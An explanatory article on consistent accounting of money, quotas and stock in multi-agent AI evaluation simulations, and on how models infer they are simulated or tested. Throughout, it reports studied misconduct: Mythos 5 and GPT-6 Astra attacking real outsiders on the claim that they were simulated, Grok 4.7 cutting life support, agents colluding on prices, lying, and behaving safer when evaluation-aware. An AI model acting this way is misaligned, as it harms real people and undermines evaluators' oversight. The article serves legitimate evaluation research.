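# Keeping money, quotas and inventory consistent when several AI agents act in one simulation

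## Money, quotas and stock shared by several agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. A tool call is a structured request, such as to read an account balance or order 60 cans of a drink. Software carries out the request and returns text, which the model reads before writing its next call. Evaluators (the companies, public institutes and academic groups that study how agents behave) often build a simulated environment, which is software that answers tool calls in place of the real bank, shop or mail server.

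Researchers use simulations mostly for practical reasons. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) filled a simulated market with synthetic customers and businesses so that they could control and repeat their experiments and explore risky behaviour safely. Simulation also saves time. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) simulated months of running a vending machine in sessions that mostly lasted five to ten hours.

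When several agents act in one environment, they may spend from the same account, draw on the same request quota, fill the same disk or buy from the same stock of goods. The environment therefore has to keep a single shared state and answer every agent from it. An agent's view is the part of that state the environment shows it at a given moment, and no agent sees the whole. Agents that compare their views can check whether the quantities add up. If one agent reports a payment of $70 and another sees the balance fall by $50, either can tell that something is wrong.

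How an agent interprets such an error depends on two beliefs. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief or suspicion that someone is testing it, and simulation awareness is its belief or suspicion that its environment, or the tool results it receives, are not real. One belief can be true while the other is false. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model correctly stated that it was being evaluated, but also stated that these people were simulated, when they were real. Researchers do not always count the two beliefs separately. For example, the classifier in *Propensity Inference* (2026) records a suspicion that the environment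 is simulated as evaluation awareness.

### Conservation rules and limit rules

A conservation rule is an equation that must always hold. For an account it reads:

closing balance = opening balance + receipts − payments

A limit rule is an inequality that must always hold, such as "balance ≥ 0" or "use ≤ quota".

Either rule can hold while the other fails. Suppose that two agents share an account with $100 in it. Both read the balance, both see $100, and each sends a supplier a payment of $70. The environment might respond in any of these ways:

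| What the environment does | Closing balance | Conservation rule | Limit rule (balance ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the second payment | $30 | Holds: 100 − 70 = 30 | Holds |
| Carries out both payments, one after the other | −$40 | Holds: 100 − 140 = −40 | Fails |
| Pays both suppliers, but subtracts each $70 from the $100 that the agent first read | $30 | Fails: 100 − 140 is not 30 | Holds |

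The last row describes a race, an error that appears only under some orderings of concurrent actions. Its closing balance is $30, the same as in the first row, so a check on the account alone would pass. To find the discrepancy, a check must also include the suppliers, who received $140 from an account that lost only $70.

An environment's author also has more freedom with a limit rule than with the other kind, because limits are partly a matter of policy. A bank may allow an overdraft of $500, in which case the rule becomes "balance ≥ −500" and the second row is valid. No bank policy would make it valid for $70 to appear from nowhere.

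### What stays constant in each case

The total amount of money in a simulation stays constant only if the sum includes every account that money can reach. For a simulated business, this includes the accounts of the suppliers, the customers and the landlord as well as the agent's. Most environments do not simulate all of these parties in full, so they need named outside accounts to stand for the rest of the world. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) used such accounts for 100 agents in a simulated economy laid out on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. Money could enter or leave the economy only through two recorded accounts, one for tourist spending and one for the government. Within the economy, the change in each agent's wallet and bank balance had to equal the sum of that agent's transactions, with receipts counted as positive and payments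 as negative.

Each item of stock is in exactly one place at any moment. A can of cola, for example, moves from the supplier to a delivery van, a warehouse, a shelf and then a customer. Each product needs its own count, because a surplus packet of crisps does not make up for a missing can of cola. Goods that expire or that someone throws away are outflows, like payments in the equation for money, and the record must show where they went.

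A purchase links money and stock. In Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, one agent runs 20 vending machines from a common warehouse, and the score is its net assets at the end:

net assets = cash + Σ (unit cost × unexpired units held), summed over all products

Stock includes units on shelves, in the warehouse and in transit. An order for 100 cans at 2 yuan each therefore lowers cash by 200 yuan, raises the value of stock by 200 yuan and leaves net assets unchanged. If the simulator left out goods in transit, each order would make net assets appear to fall for the three days until delivery.

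Storage works much like stock. The space in use at the end equals the space in use at the start, plus what the agents wrote, minus what they deleted. Used and free space always add up to the capacity, and used space may not exceed the quota.

A rate limit, which caps how many requests a service will accept in a given period, behaves differently because nobody receives what an agent spends. The allowance comes back with time:

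remaining = opening allowance + refill − use, where the refill stops once the allowance is full

Suppose an allowance of 60 requests refills at one per second. A sudden burst of 40 requests leaves 20, and ten seconds later 30 remain if no one has made another request. If one agent reads 20 and then another reads 30 ten seconds later, the readings are consistent. The same two readings from a bank account with no deposits would prove an error.

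### Shared state in existing environments

The AI testing company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods by email and sells them from a vending machine. Its money is in its account or, until someone collects it, in the machine, and its goods are in storage or in the machine. The main agent can read its balance and its storage directly, but it must instruct a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Two agents therefore work on one stock, although the benchmark is nominally single-agent. The simulator caps each day's sales at the number of units available.

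Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, it adds suppliers who act against the agent's interest, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who demand refunds, all of which affect the accounts. The original score counted cash plus unsold goods at their wholesale price, while Vending-Bench 2 counts only the money balance at the end of the year. A crate lost in transit therefore reduced the original score by the crate's value at once, but it reduces the new score only through the sales the agent could have made from it.

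Shi and colleagues describe the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several competing agents each have one machine. The agents mainly share a market rather than an account, but they can also communicate. The trade publication Vending Times, in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), reported that the models in one test exchanged emails under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street. Such agents could also discuss balances and deliveries. If one sold goods to another, the same payment would have to appear in both balances, which double-entry bookkeeping is designed to handle.

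Magentic Marketplace, from Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University, puts more of the state in one place. Customer and business agents are separate programs that connect to a central server, which keeps a catalogue of businesses, carries messages and handles payments. Its designers set "transaction integrity" across all interactions as a goal. Agents can only search, send texts, send order proposals, send payments and fetch new messages. A proposal lists items, quantities and prices, and each payment identifies the proposal it accepts, which ties it to an agreed amount. The restaurant records that Bansal and colleagues describe hold menu items and prices but no stock quantities, and the customer records hold target prices but no bank balances. A market built only from those fields would not track whether a restaurant had run out of food or a customer had run out of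 money.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps far more detailed records of goods. It simulates a second-hand marketplace where 100 agents buy from and sell to one another. It stores each unit's owner and its condition when it entered the market, along with listings, offers, scheduled meetings and shipments. An event log records every tool call, including those the platform blocked. Each step covers two simulated hours, and on average 67 to 77 agents act in it. They all choose their actions based on the state at the start of the step, and the platform then applies those actions one agent at a time in a fixed order. An agent late in that order may therefore act on information that is dozens of actions out of date.

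BazaarBench does not reserve a unit when a seller accepts an offer. A seller with one tablet can therefore promise it to two buyers, and under ordinary instructions all five models that Wang and colleagues tested attempted something like this. Wang and colleagues allowed it on purpose, because people who arrange sales by message on real platforms can do the same, and overcommitment is one of the failures that the benchmark counts. A double promise breaks a conservation rule only if both sales complete, because one tablet has then become two.

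### Wrong results and changed behaviour

An arithmetic error can corrupt the result of an evaluation even if no agent notices it. This is clearest when a benchmark's score is an account balance, because any error in the balance changes the score by the same amount. The longest run that Backlund and Petersson report lasted 222 simulated days. If the simulator had failed to charge the $2 daily fee, that agent would have ended with $444 more, on a starting balance of $500.

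Small accounting errors matter most when the measured effect is also small. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents and found that they still held 96.7% of the money after 311 simulated hours. The missing 3.3% is about 165 rupees per agent, and a bug that removed that amount from each recipient would have produced the same figure with no spending at all. A bug that affected all 100 agents equally would have cancelled out, because the study compared the recipients with the 80 agents who received nothing. The researchers also checked the estimate against purchases in their transaction records, which gave 4.0% spent instead of 3.3%, and neither figure differed reliably from zero.

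BazaarBench shows how much a rule about goods can change agents' measured earnings. The tested agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 when instructed to exploit other traders. Most of the increase came from sales of items that the sellers had never held, each of which counted as income at its full price. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the averages, assuming that any buyer who inspected the goods would have found a missing or overstated item and refused it. The averages became $17.65 and $18.18, reducing the gain from $13 to about 50 cents.

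Inspections did not protect buyers in the simulation. The inspection tool returned a quality value stored with the listing, and where no real item matched the listing, the simulator had drawn that value from the range the seller advertised. A buyer could therefore inspect a phone that did not exist and get a value consistent with the advertisement. This value fell within the advertised range in 1,407 of the 1,422 sales that the recalculation rejected. Wang and colleagues disclose this and present the recalculated figures as the result of a stated rule. However, the recalculation cannot show what buyers would have done with accurate readings, and the $33 partly reflects how easily nonexistent goods could be sold in this market.

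The other harm arises when an agent does notice an error, or thinks it has. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided it had closed its business, saw the $2 daily fee still leaving its account, and tried to contact the FBI. The charge was correct, but disputing it had become the focus of the run.

An agent may also quietly conclude that nothing around it is real and act differently from then on. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, which includes how realistic tool responses are. Suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, because some risks arise only in situations where nobody yet deploys a model, but the builder can fix a balance that does not add up.

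It is less certain how much such suspicion changes behavior. *SayDo* (2026), which tests language models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it voiced a suspicion of being tested, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is a correlation, and the paper reports no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation, considered refusing, and carried out the instruction anyway. The evidence that realism as a whole reduces suspicion is better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that three measures of evaluation awareness for GPT-5.2 in a simulated deployment stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use, much closer than in hand-built tests. Neither result isolates the effect of arithmetic.

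An environment can also change its agents' behaviour when its accounts are correct. Suppose one agent reads a shared balance of $100, a second agent pays a $70 bill, and a third then reads $30. The state and the score are both correct. But if the first and third agents compare balances without knowing about the bill, they can't explain the $70 difference unless they can look up the payment.

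## How agents check the numbers and what they infer from errors

An agent can usually check several places to explain a difference between two balances. When it buys printer paper for $75, the purchase tool returns a receipt, the balance falls by $75, the bank statement gains a line and the seller's records gain an order. All four record the same purchase, so a mismatch between any two reveals an error. Mismatches can occur in a carelessly built environment because a different piece of code may produce each record.

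The comparison takes very little skill. Money, units of stock and requests are counted exactly, so a discrepancy of one dollar is as definite as one of a thousand. They also add linearly, so three purchases lower a balance by the sum of their prices, whatever order the agents make them in. Checking that 120 + 75 is 195 requires no judgment, unlike deciding whether a simulated supplier's emails sound like a real supplier's.

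An agent can sometimes check a result using only its own request. In an example from *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests how well language models simulate environments, a tool call asked for a trend analysis of shares in one company, Toyota. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was writing the tool's response, made up an analysis of Sony and reported that it had analysed two companies. An agent that had sent this request could have found the error by comparing the number of companies in the request with the number in the response.

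Agents find errors much harder to notice when they have nothing to check their results against. During pilot runs for *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of whether agents comply with instructions, the test environment returned the same plausible figures for every portfolio, so agents could not detect their own mistakes. It also ignored misspelled field names, so an agent could believe it had filtered a database when it had received the whole thing. The researchers discarded 51 runs in total.

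*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company where AI agents divide up work on behalf of their employees. The study lost eight runs to a faulty calendar tool, which could show a day as empty when an agent entered that day as both the start and end date. The agent believed the result and offered meeting times when its employee was busy.

### Three purchases from one account

A shared account gives agents something to compare. Suppose that it opens with $1,000 and that agents A, B and C spend $120, $75 and $240. The total is $435, so the balance should be $565, but the environment shows $640. According to the environment, then, only $360 has left the account. Agents can subtract the spending they know about from that $360 and see how much remains for others to explain:

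| Who compares notes | Spending they know about | Fall in the balance | Left for others to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $120 | $360 | $240 |
| B alone | $75 | $360 | $285 |
| C alone | $240 | $360 | $120 |
| A and B | $195 | $360 | $165 |
| B and C | $315 | $360 | $45 |
| A and C | $360 | $360 | $0 |
| A, B and C | $435 | $360 | −$75 |

Alone, each agent finds money missing that it did not spend and can blame the others. A and C together get a remainder of exactly zero, which looks like confirmation that B bought nothing. Once B adds its receipt, the sum becomes impossible, because the three have spent $75 more than has left the account. In general, a group of agents has found a discrepancy when:

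known payments > opening balance + money received − closing balance

The agents can also identify the lost purchase, because B's $75 is the only payment, or combination of payments, that matches the gap. More purchases would make this less certain. If C had paid $165 and $75 separately instead of $240 at once, the agents could not tell whether B's $75 or C's was missing.

If the agents know the order of the payments, they can guess what went wrong without seeing the environment's code. A's payment left $880. If B and C both read that balance before paying, and C's result then overwrote B's, this race condition would leave 880 − 240 = $640, which matches the displayed balance.

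Before they call it an error, they need to rule out ordinary explanations. Someone may have paid $75 into the account, the seller may have refunded B, or the bank may still list B's payment as pending. A complete statement would show any of these.

An error in the other direction is easier to explain. If the environment had charged B twice, the balance would be $490, which is $75 too low given what the three agents had spent. They could attribute the difference to a bank fee or a charge by a fourth agent.

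Trying to stop the agents from talking to one another may not avoid the problem, because builders can't assume that separate views will stay separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged messages.

### Clocks and missing crew members

The closest recorded cases of agents noticing flaws in an environment involve other things they can count or measure, especially time. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four. In early runs, agents inferred that they were in a simulation, and Habdank collected the cues they reported. One was that sensor timestamps counted up from zero instead of giving a date. Another was that two readings from the same shift had the same timestamp,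 as if the clock had stopped.

Some of the faults came close to breaking a conservation rule. Crew members briefly disappeared from their compartments, although they had no way to leave the habitat. This is the same kind of error as a can of cola missing from inventory. Some flows were scaled incorrectly when the simulation ran in shorter steps, which can make a tank's level inconsistent with the amounts that have entered and left it.

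Habdank corrected these faults. He fixed the frozen clock by making every tool call advance simulated time slightly. The clock in Trilemma also advanced with each tool call, and the agents there treated the movement itself as a cue. One agent worked out from its own clock readings that the simulator added about five seconds for each check for new messages, so four minutes would take about 48 checks.

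Taraz and colleagues looked for such remarks from 350 agents, across 70 runs of five agents each. They found 38 agents that treated the environment as simulated but did not otherwise suspect that anyone had constructed the situation. About 85% of these agents' remarks about the simulation concerned the clock. Another 90 agents suspected that the situation, the people or the data had been made up for them, and most of those reasoned about what the scenario was meant to test. A moving clock therefore seems to have led agents to notice that the environment was simulated more often than it led them to work out the purpose of the exercise.

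Quotas also depend on the clock, because a request allowance refills over time. If an agent sees the allowance rise while the timestamp stays the same, it can infer that one of the two is wrong.

Consistency can also make an agent trust its environment. In one of Habdank's later runs, an agent received a message meant to persuade it that keeping the crew alive was not its job. The agent refused, citing the habitat's physical consistency as a reason to disbelieve the message. This was one report among 672 episodes, so it shows only that an agent can reason this way.

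### What models concluded in AISI's tests

Järviniemi and colleagues provide the most direct figures on how often models decide that their tool results are fake. They wanted to know whether Mythos 5's attack on outsiders was an isolated case, so they ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers looked for attacks on anyone else, such as a volunteer who maintains open-source software. None of the tool calls reached a real system; another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, wrote the tool results through an internal version of Petri, a program for testing one model with another.

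Opus 5 also classified each model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A run counted only if the model confidently stated that its tool results were fabricated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%. Every other model did so in less than 10%.

All of these statements were correct, because Opus 5 had made up the results. But every exercise was simulated, so the figures can't show how often the same models would make such statements about real tools.

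The researchers separately counted how often models discussed whether internet services such as GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, were simulated. Most models considered this in a majority of runs, and all except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. A cybersecurity exercise may well include a working imitation of GitHub, so a model can reasonably think GitHub is fake and still trust its tools. AISI notes that it is not always clear whether a model means that the services are simulated or that its tools are.

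One excerpt from Mythos 5 mentions a quota. After concluding that "GitHub" was inventing its contents on demand, the model listed several things it now considered simulated: a security certificate, the Linux project's statistics and "the rate limits". The excerpt doesn't show that the rate limits were wrong. The model may have used them as evidence, or it may have reached its conclusion for other reasons and then applied it to them. In another excerpt, Mythos 5 took a security certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub.

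When Opus 5 was the model under test, it considered a more rigorous check, which was to test a certificate mathematically. A genuine certificate has to pass this test, so Opus 5 reasoned that if the certificate failed, the tool's earlier report of success must have been made up. An agent can check a sum of receipts in the same way, by doing the calculation itself instead of relying on what a tool reports.

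AISI's other report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), covers the same evaluation in more detail for OpenAI's models. Souly and colleagues checked by hand some of the errors that Astra claimed to have found, and at least one was real. Astra pointed out that the code in a simulated CAPTCHA compared the word "rotate" with a setting that could only be true or false, so the comparison could never succeed.

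Astra also reported errors that did not exist. It claimed that a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from a file, was probably synthetic because it had 63 characters instead of the required 64. The researchers counted 64. They report that Astra "occasionally" found real inaccuracies and "sometimes" asserted false ones, but give no totals for either. Astra made these claims after AISI had improved its simulator, partly by giving the simulator a tool for computing hashes.

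A model that miscounts characters may also make mistakes when adding up receipts, since both tasks require exactness. An agent could therefore report that $75 is missing from accounts that are correct. A builder who finds such a claim in a transcript should redo the sum before changing the environment.

### From an error to a simulation

Real systems make mistakes as well. Shops miscount their stock, and banks can take days to show a payment. How strongly an error points to a simulation depends on how often the same error happens in real systems, and Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

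odds of a simulation after the error = odds before × (error rate in simulations ÷ error rate in real systems)

Suppose an unexplained gap appears in 2% of simulated sessions and 0.5% of real ones. Finding a gap then quadruples the odds that the session is simulated. An agent that started at even odds should become 80% confident that it is in a simulation, but one that knew that one session in 100 was simulated should be about 4% confident. If gaps were equally common in simulated and real sessions, finding one should not change the agent's estimate.

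Models sometimes conclude that they are in a simulation when they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of a 0.76% simulation awareness rate in its internal deployment traffic, which was real work. This rate can't be compared directly with Astra's 89% because the tasks and measurement methods differed. Still, such mistakes make a model's statement that it is in a simulation weak evidence that it is, and AISI draws the same conclusion.

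Models can reason poorly about whether something is simulated. In July, Mythos 5 targeted a person who maintained a small software project. AISI later asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real, and catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in their answers. All 15 supported the false conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Several of these arguments relied on numbers. Mythos 5 noted that each release of the software had been downloaded only two or three times, and took the uniform counts as a sign of automated staging. AISI puts the frequency of this argument at 43%. Low download counts are normal for a small project. Mythos 5 also called timestamps from 2026 "future-dated", although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. It even took agreement between independent sources as a sign of simulation.

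None of these numbers was wrong, so an agent could find even perfect accounts suspicious. AISI suspects motivated reasoning, in which Mythos 5 favoured whichever conclusion let it continue its task, in this case that the maintainer was simulated and attacking them was therefore acceptable. Souly and colleagues raise a similar possibility for GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes cited the simulated environment as a justification for attacking outsiders. The belief may have caused the attack, or Astra may have used it to excuse an attack it would have made anyway. In the second case, correcting an error in the environment would not change the behaviour.

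An experiment could help separate these explanations. In otherwise identical sessions, one group of agents would see the correct $565 in the shared account, a second would see the incorrect $640, and a third would see $640 with a statement listing B's payment as pending. If suspicion rose only in the second group, the unexplained error would be the likely cause.

There appears to be no published experiment that tests errors in balances, quotas or stock one at a time. Habdank corrected many faults in the habitat, so his results can't show how much any one of them mattered. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark whose cues researchers can switch on and off separately, and a wrong balance could be added as one of those cues.

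### Suspicion and behaviour

Even if wrong balances make agents suspicious, they may not change how the agents act. AISI tested the link between suspicion and action in a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident. Researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

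With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. So, at least in this case, changing what the model said about its target had little effect on its behavior. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The habitat study suggests the same about simulation awareness. In its reasoning, xAI's Grok 4.7 often called the habitat a simulation before any attack message arrived. Such remarks appeared in five of six episodes when the system prompt presented the attacker's channel as a trusted source of assignments, and in five of six when it presented the channel as messages from a peer. The agent cut off life support in all six trusted-source episodes and in none of the peer episodes. Habdank concludes that the description of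 the channel caused the difference. With only six episodes in each group, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect of simulation awareness.

Taraz and colleagues found that suspecting an evaluation had no large effect on agents' honesty. Two agents in each run had a private reason for refusing a task and were pressed to explain themselves. Of those that suspected an evaluation, 83% made a false or misleading claim, compared with 74% of those that voiced no suspicion of any kind. Most of the difference arose because two DeepSeek models were more suspicious than the other models and more deceptive in general.

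Experiments that directly change models' reasoning have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model took covert actions by adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found at most small effects on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one benchmark. In a post about situational awareness, OpenAI accepts that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

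Evaluation awareness and simulation awareness may also bias a result in opposite directions. As Järviniemi and colleagues explain, a model that recognises a test of its alignment may behave better than it otherwise would, so the test underestimates the risk. If a model thinks its targets are simulated, it may feel free to attack them, and the test overestimates the risk. An accounting error could lead a model to either belief. AISI found Astra's simulation awareness too high to trust its results in the reconstruction of the incident, so it left them out of the main analysis.

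A model may also suspect something without writing it down. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers described it as at least partly an alignment test. The question may have prompted the idea, so the 45% doesn't show what the model believed while it worked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a clearer case. Researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they were being tested.

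Researchers' findings also depend on whether they read agents' reports or their reasoning. After Habdank corrected the clocks, names and flows in his habitat, agents almost stopped using "simulation" or similar words in their reports, with such words appearing in just 3 of the 672 episodes. But some models also returned their reasoning, and in its reasoning Grok 4.7 used such words in 54 of 72 episodes before any attack began, usually during its first shift.

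## Recording money and stock in a double-entry ledger

If the environment stored the shared account's balance in the earlier example as a single number, C's purchase could overwrite B's and leave the balance at $640 instead of $565. A ledger prevents this because software records each transfer by adding an entry, never changes existing entries, and can recompute every balance from them. B's $75 and C's $240 would be separate entries, so neither could erase the other.

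In double entry, each transfer makes equal and opposite changes to two accounts. Businesses have kept their books this way since at least the 13th century, according to TigerBeetle's *Debit/Credit*, part of the documentation for a database that stores financial transfers. An author can set up such a ledger in four steps:

1. **List every account and stock location.** Each place that can hold money, such as a wallet, a bank account or a machine's cash box, gets an account. Each place that can hold goods, such as a shelf, a warehouse or a van, gets an account for every product.
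2. **Add accounts for the outside world.** These cover parties such as suppliers and landlords.
3. **Allow changes only as transfers.** A transfer names one account to take from, one account to add to and a single amount. No other code may change a balance.
4. **Compute balances from the transfers.** If the environment also stores balances to save time, it should treat them as copies and check them against the transfers.

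The sum over all accounts then cannot change. If the balances add up to T, a transfer of x takes x from one account and adds x to another, so the new sum is T − x + x = T. The same holds for every later transfer, whatever the agents buy and in whatever order.

This proof depends on the third step. BAM Engine's *Source code for bamengine.events.production*, from a program that simulates an economy of firms and workers, splits wage payments into two events. Firms deduct their wage bill in the first, and workers add their wages to their income in the second. The total stays constant as long as both events arrive at the same figure. Unlike a single transfer, which uses one figure for both sides, this design doesn't ensure that the two match, so a later change to one event could create or destroy money.

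### One day in a shop

Suppose that agents A and B hold $300 and $200, and that a shop holds 12 units of a drink priced at $2.50. A buys five units, B buys four, and the company that operates the marketplace charges the shop a $2 fee. The money moves like this:

| Step | A | B | Shop | Operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balances | $300.00 | $200.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $500.00 |
| A pays for 5 units | $287.50 | $200.00 | $12.50 | $0.00 | $500.00 |
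| B pays for 4 units | $287.50 | $190.00 | $22.50 | $0.00 | $500.00 |
| Shop pays the fee | $287.50 | $190.00 | $20.50 | $2.00 | $500.00 |

The drinks have their own accounts and their own total:

| Step | A | B | Shop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| A receives 5 units | 5 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| B receives 4 units | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Shop pays the fee | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

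The ledger for the day contains five transfers, because each purchase needs one for the money and one for the drinks. The environment has to make both transfers in a single transaction, a group of reads and writes that takes effect completely or not at all. Otherwise, a crash halfway through A's purchase could leave A $12.50 poorer with no drinks, while the totals stayed at $500 and 12 drinks.

Other mistakes can also leave the totals unchanged. If the environment charged A twice, A would end with $275.00 and the shop with $33.00, but the total would still be $500. The total would also stay the same if the price were wrong or the payment went to the wrong shop. A would notice any of these mistakes from its receipt. The author therefore needs to compare each purchase with its transfers. For example, a purchase of five units at $2.50 each must match one payment of $12.50 and one movement of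 five units, both between A and the shop.

### Where money and goods enter and leave

Accountants would record the most common events in a simulated business as follows:

| Event | Money | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Employer → worker | None |
| Delivery | Shop → supplier | Supplier → in transit → warehouse |
| Spoilage | None | Shelf → spoiled goods |
| Fee | Shop → operator | None |
| Refund | Shop → customer | Customer → shelf, or spoiled goods if damaged |

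A single account called "outside world" would be enough to make the totals balance, but separate accounts are worth the extra work because they show where things went. Suppose an agent counts one drink on the shop's shelf at the end of the day, when 12 − 9 = 3 should remain. If the two missing drinks expired, the spoilage account lists them with a date, and the agent can stop looking. A single outside account would show only that two drinks had left, so the agent couldn't tell spoilage from theft or an unrecorded sale.

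Outside accounts usually go below zero. A supplier that starts at zero and delivers 12 drinks has a stock of −12, which means only that it has sent out 12 more than it has taken back. The author should therefore exempt these accounts from limit rules such as "stock ≥ 0".

That exemption can let errors in the outside accounts go unnoticed. If the shop pays $200 for a $20 delivery, the extra $180 goes into the supplier's account and the ledger still balances. Simple checks on each outside account can catch many such errors. For example, refunds should not exceed sales, and the account that collects the $2 daily fee in Vending-Bench should have received exactly $60 after 30 days.

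Some economic models represent the outside world as agents. Modeling Commons' *01 ModEco V1.39* describes a simulated economy of farmers and workers in which every exchange of goods is matched by cash of exactly equal value. Two immortal agents, the "Materiel Manager" and the "Estate Manager", act in the background as a kind of passive central government. These permanent counterparties are useful because the farmers and workers eventually die.

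### Cents, currencies and corrections

The ledger should store money as a whole number of cents, so that $2.50 is 250 and sums are exact. Most programming languages store a decimal such as 0.1 as a binary approximation, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. An exact check of the totals would then report rounding errors that do not matter. If the check ignored small differences to avoid this, it would also miss real errors of the same size.

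Dividing money can leave a remainder. Suppose a simulated government collects $1,234.56 in tax and shares it equally among 100 agents. Each share is 1,234.56 cents. If the environment rounds every share up to 1,235 cents, it pays out $1,235.00 and creates 44 cents. If it rounds every share down to 1,234 cents, 56 cents remain, which it can give to 56 agents as one extra cent each or leave in the government's account. Either is fine as long as the simulation's author chooses a rule and the payments, plus any money the government keeps, add up to the amount collected.

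An amount calculated from a percentage needs rounding only once. An 8% tax on $2.70 is 21.6 cents, which rounds to 22. If the buyer's code rounded up and the tax office's code rounded down, the buyer would pay 22 cents and the tax office would receive 21.

Each currency needs its own total, just as each product does. If A exchanges $100 for €92, the ledger records $100 moving from A to a currency dealer and €92 moving from the dealer to A. TigerBeetle's *Data Modeling* puts accounts in different currencies on separate ledgers. These accounts cannot trade directly, so an exchange consists of two linked transfers that succeed or fail together. A combined total in dollars is not a suitable check because it can change without any transfer. If the rate moves from €0.92 to €0.90 per dollar, the value of A's €92 rises from $100 to $102.22.

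When an entry is wrong, its author should correct it with a new entry. Suppose the operator accidentally charges the shop its $2 fee twice, which lowers the shop's balance to $18.50. Deleting the extra charge would restore the balance to $20.50, but an agent that had already read $18.50 would have a figure that no record explains. A $2 refund from the operator, labelled as a correction, also restores the balance and keeps the history. TigerBeetle enforces this practice. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) explains that nobody can change a transfer once it exists, and that a user who wants to undo one has to create another that compensates for it.

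### Posted, held and available amounts

So far every transfer has taken effect at once. Often an agent commits money before it pays, for example when it orders goods that the seller has yet to ship. This calls for three amounts:

- The **posted** amount is what completed transfers have put into the account, minus what they have taken out.
- The **held** amount is what the owner has promised to others but not yet paid.
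- The **available** amount is what the owner can still spend or promise.

The three amounts obey one identity:

available = posted − held

B ended the day with $190. If B then orders $40 of snacks, the environment places a hold, a form of reservation, on $40. Suppose that the seller runs short and ships only $35 worth:

| Step | Posted | Held | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | $190 | $0 | $190 |
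| B orders $40 of snacks | $190 | $40 | $150 |
| Seller ships and charges $35 | $155 | $0 | $155 |

The identity works the same way for stock, where the posted amount is the number of units on hand. The shop has three drinks left. If it sets two aside for B, it still has three on hand, with two held and one available. When the environment enforces this identity, the shop cannot promise the same drink to two buyers. BazaarBench deliberately has no such rule, so its sellers could promise one tablet twice.

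Holds do not affect the conservation rule, because they move nothing, and the posted balances across all accounts still add up to the same total. But when B orders the snacks, the sum of the available balances falls by $40 and no other account gains anything, so a test that added up available balances would report a loss that had not happened.

Agents can confuse posted and available balances. If one tool returns B's posted balance and another returns the available balance, and both call the result "balance", two agents will see $190 and $150 and have no way to explain the difference. Each tool should label the balance it returns as posted or available and, ideally, list the holds.

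An author also has to decide what to do about money that someone has promised to B. In TigerBeetle, a promise of incoming money does not increase what an account can spend. When an author switches on overdraft protection for an account, the database rejects a payment if:

outgoing held + outgoing posted + new payment > incoming posted

B has received $200, spent $10 and promised $40. TigerBeetle would reject a payment of $160, because that would bring the left side to $210. It would allow a payment of $150, the available balance in the table, because that would bring the left side to exactly $200.

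### TigerBeetle and SQL databases

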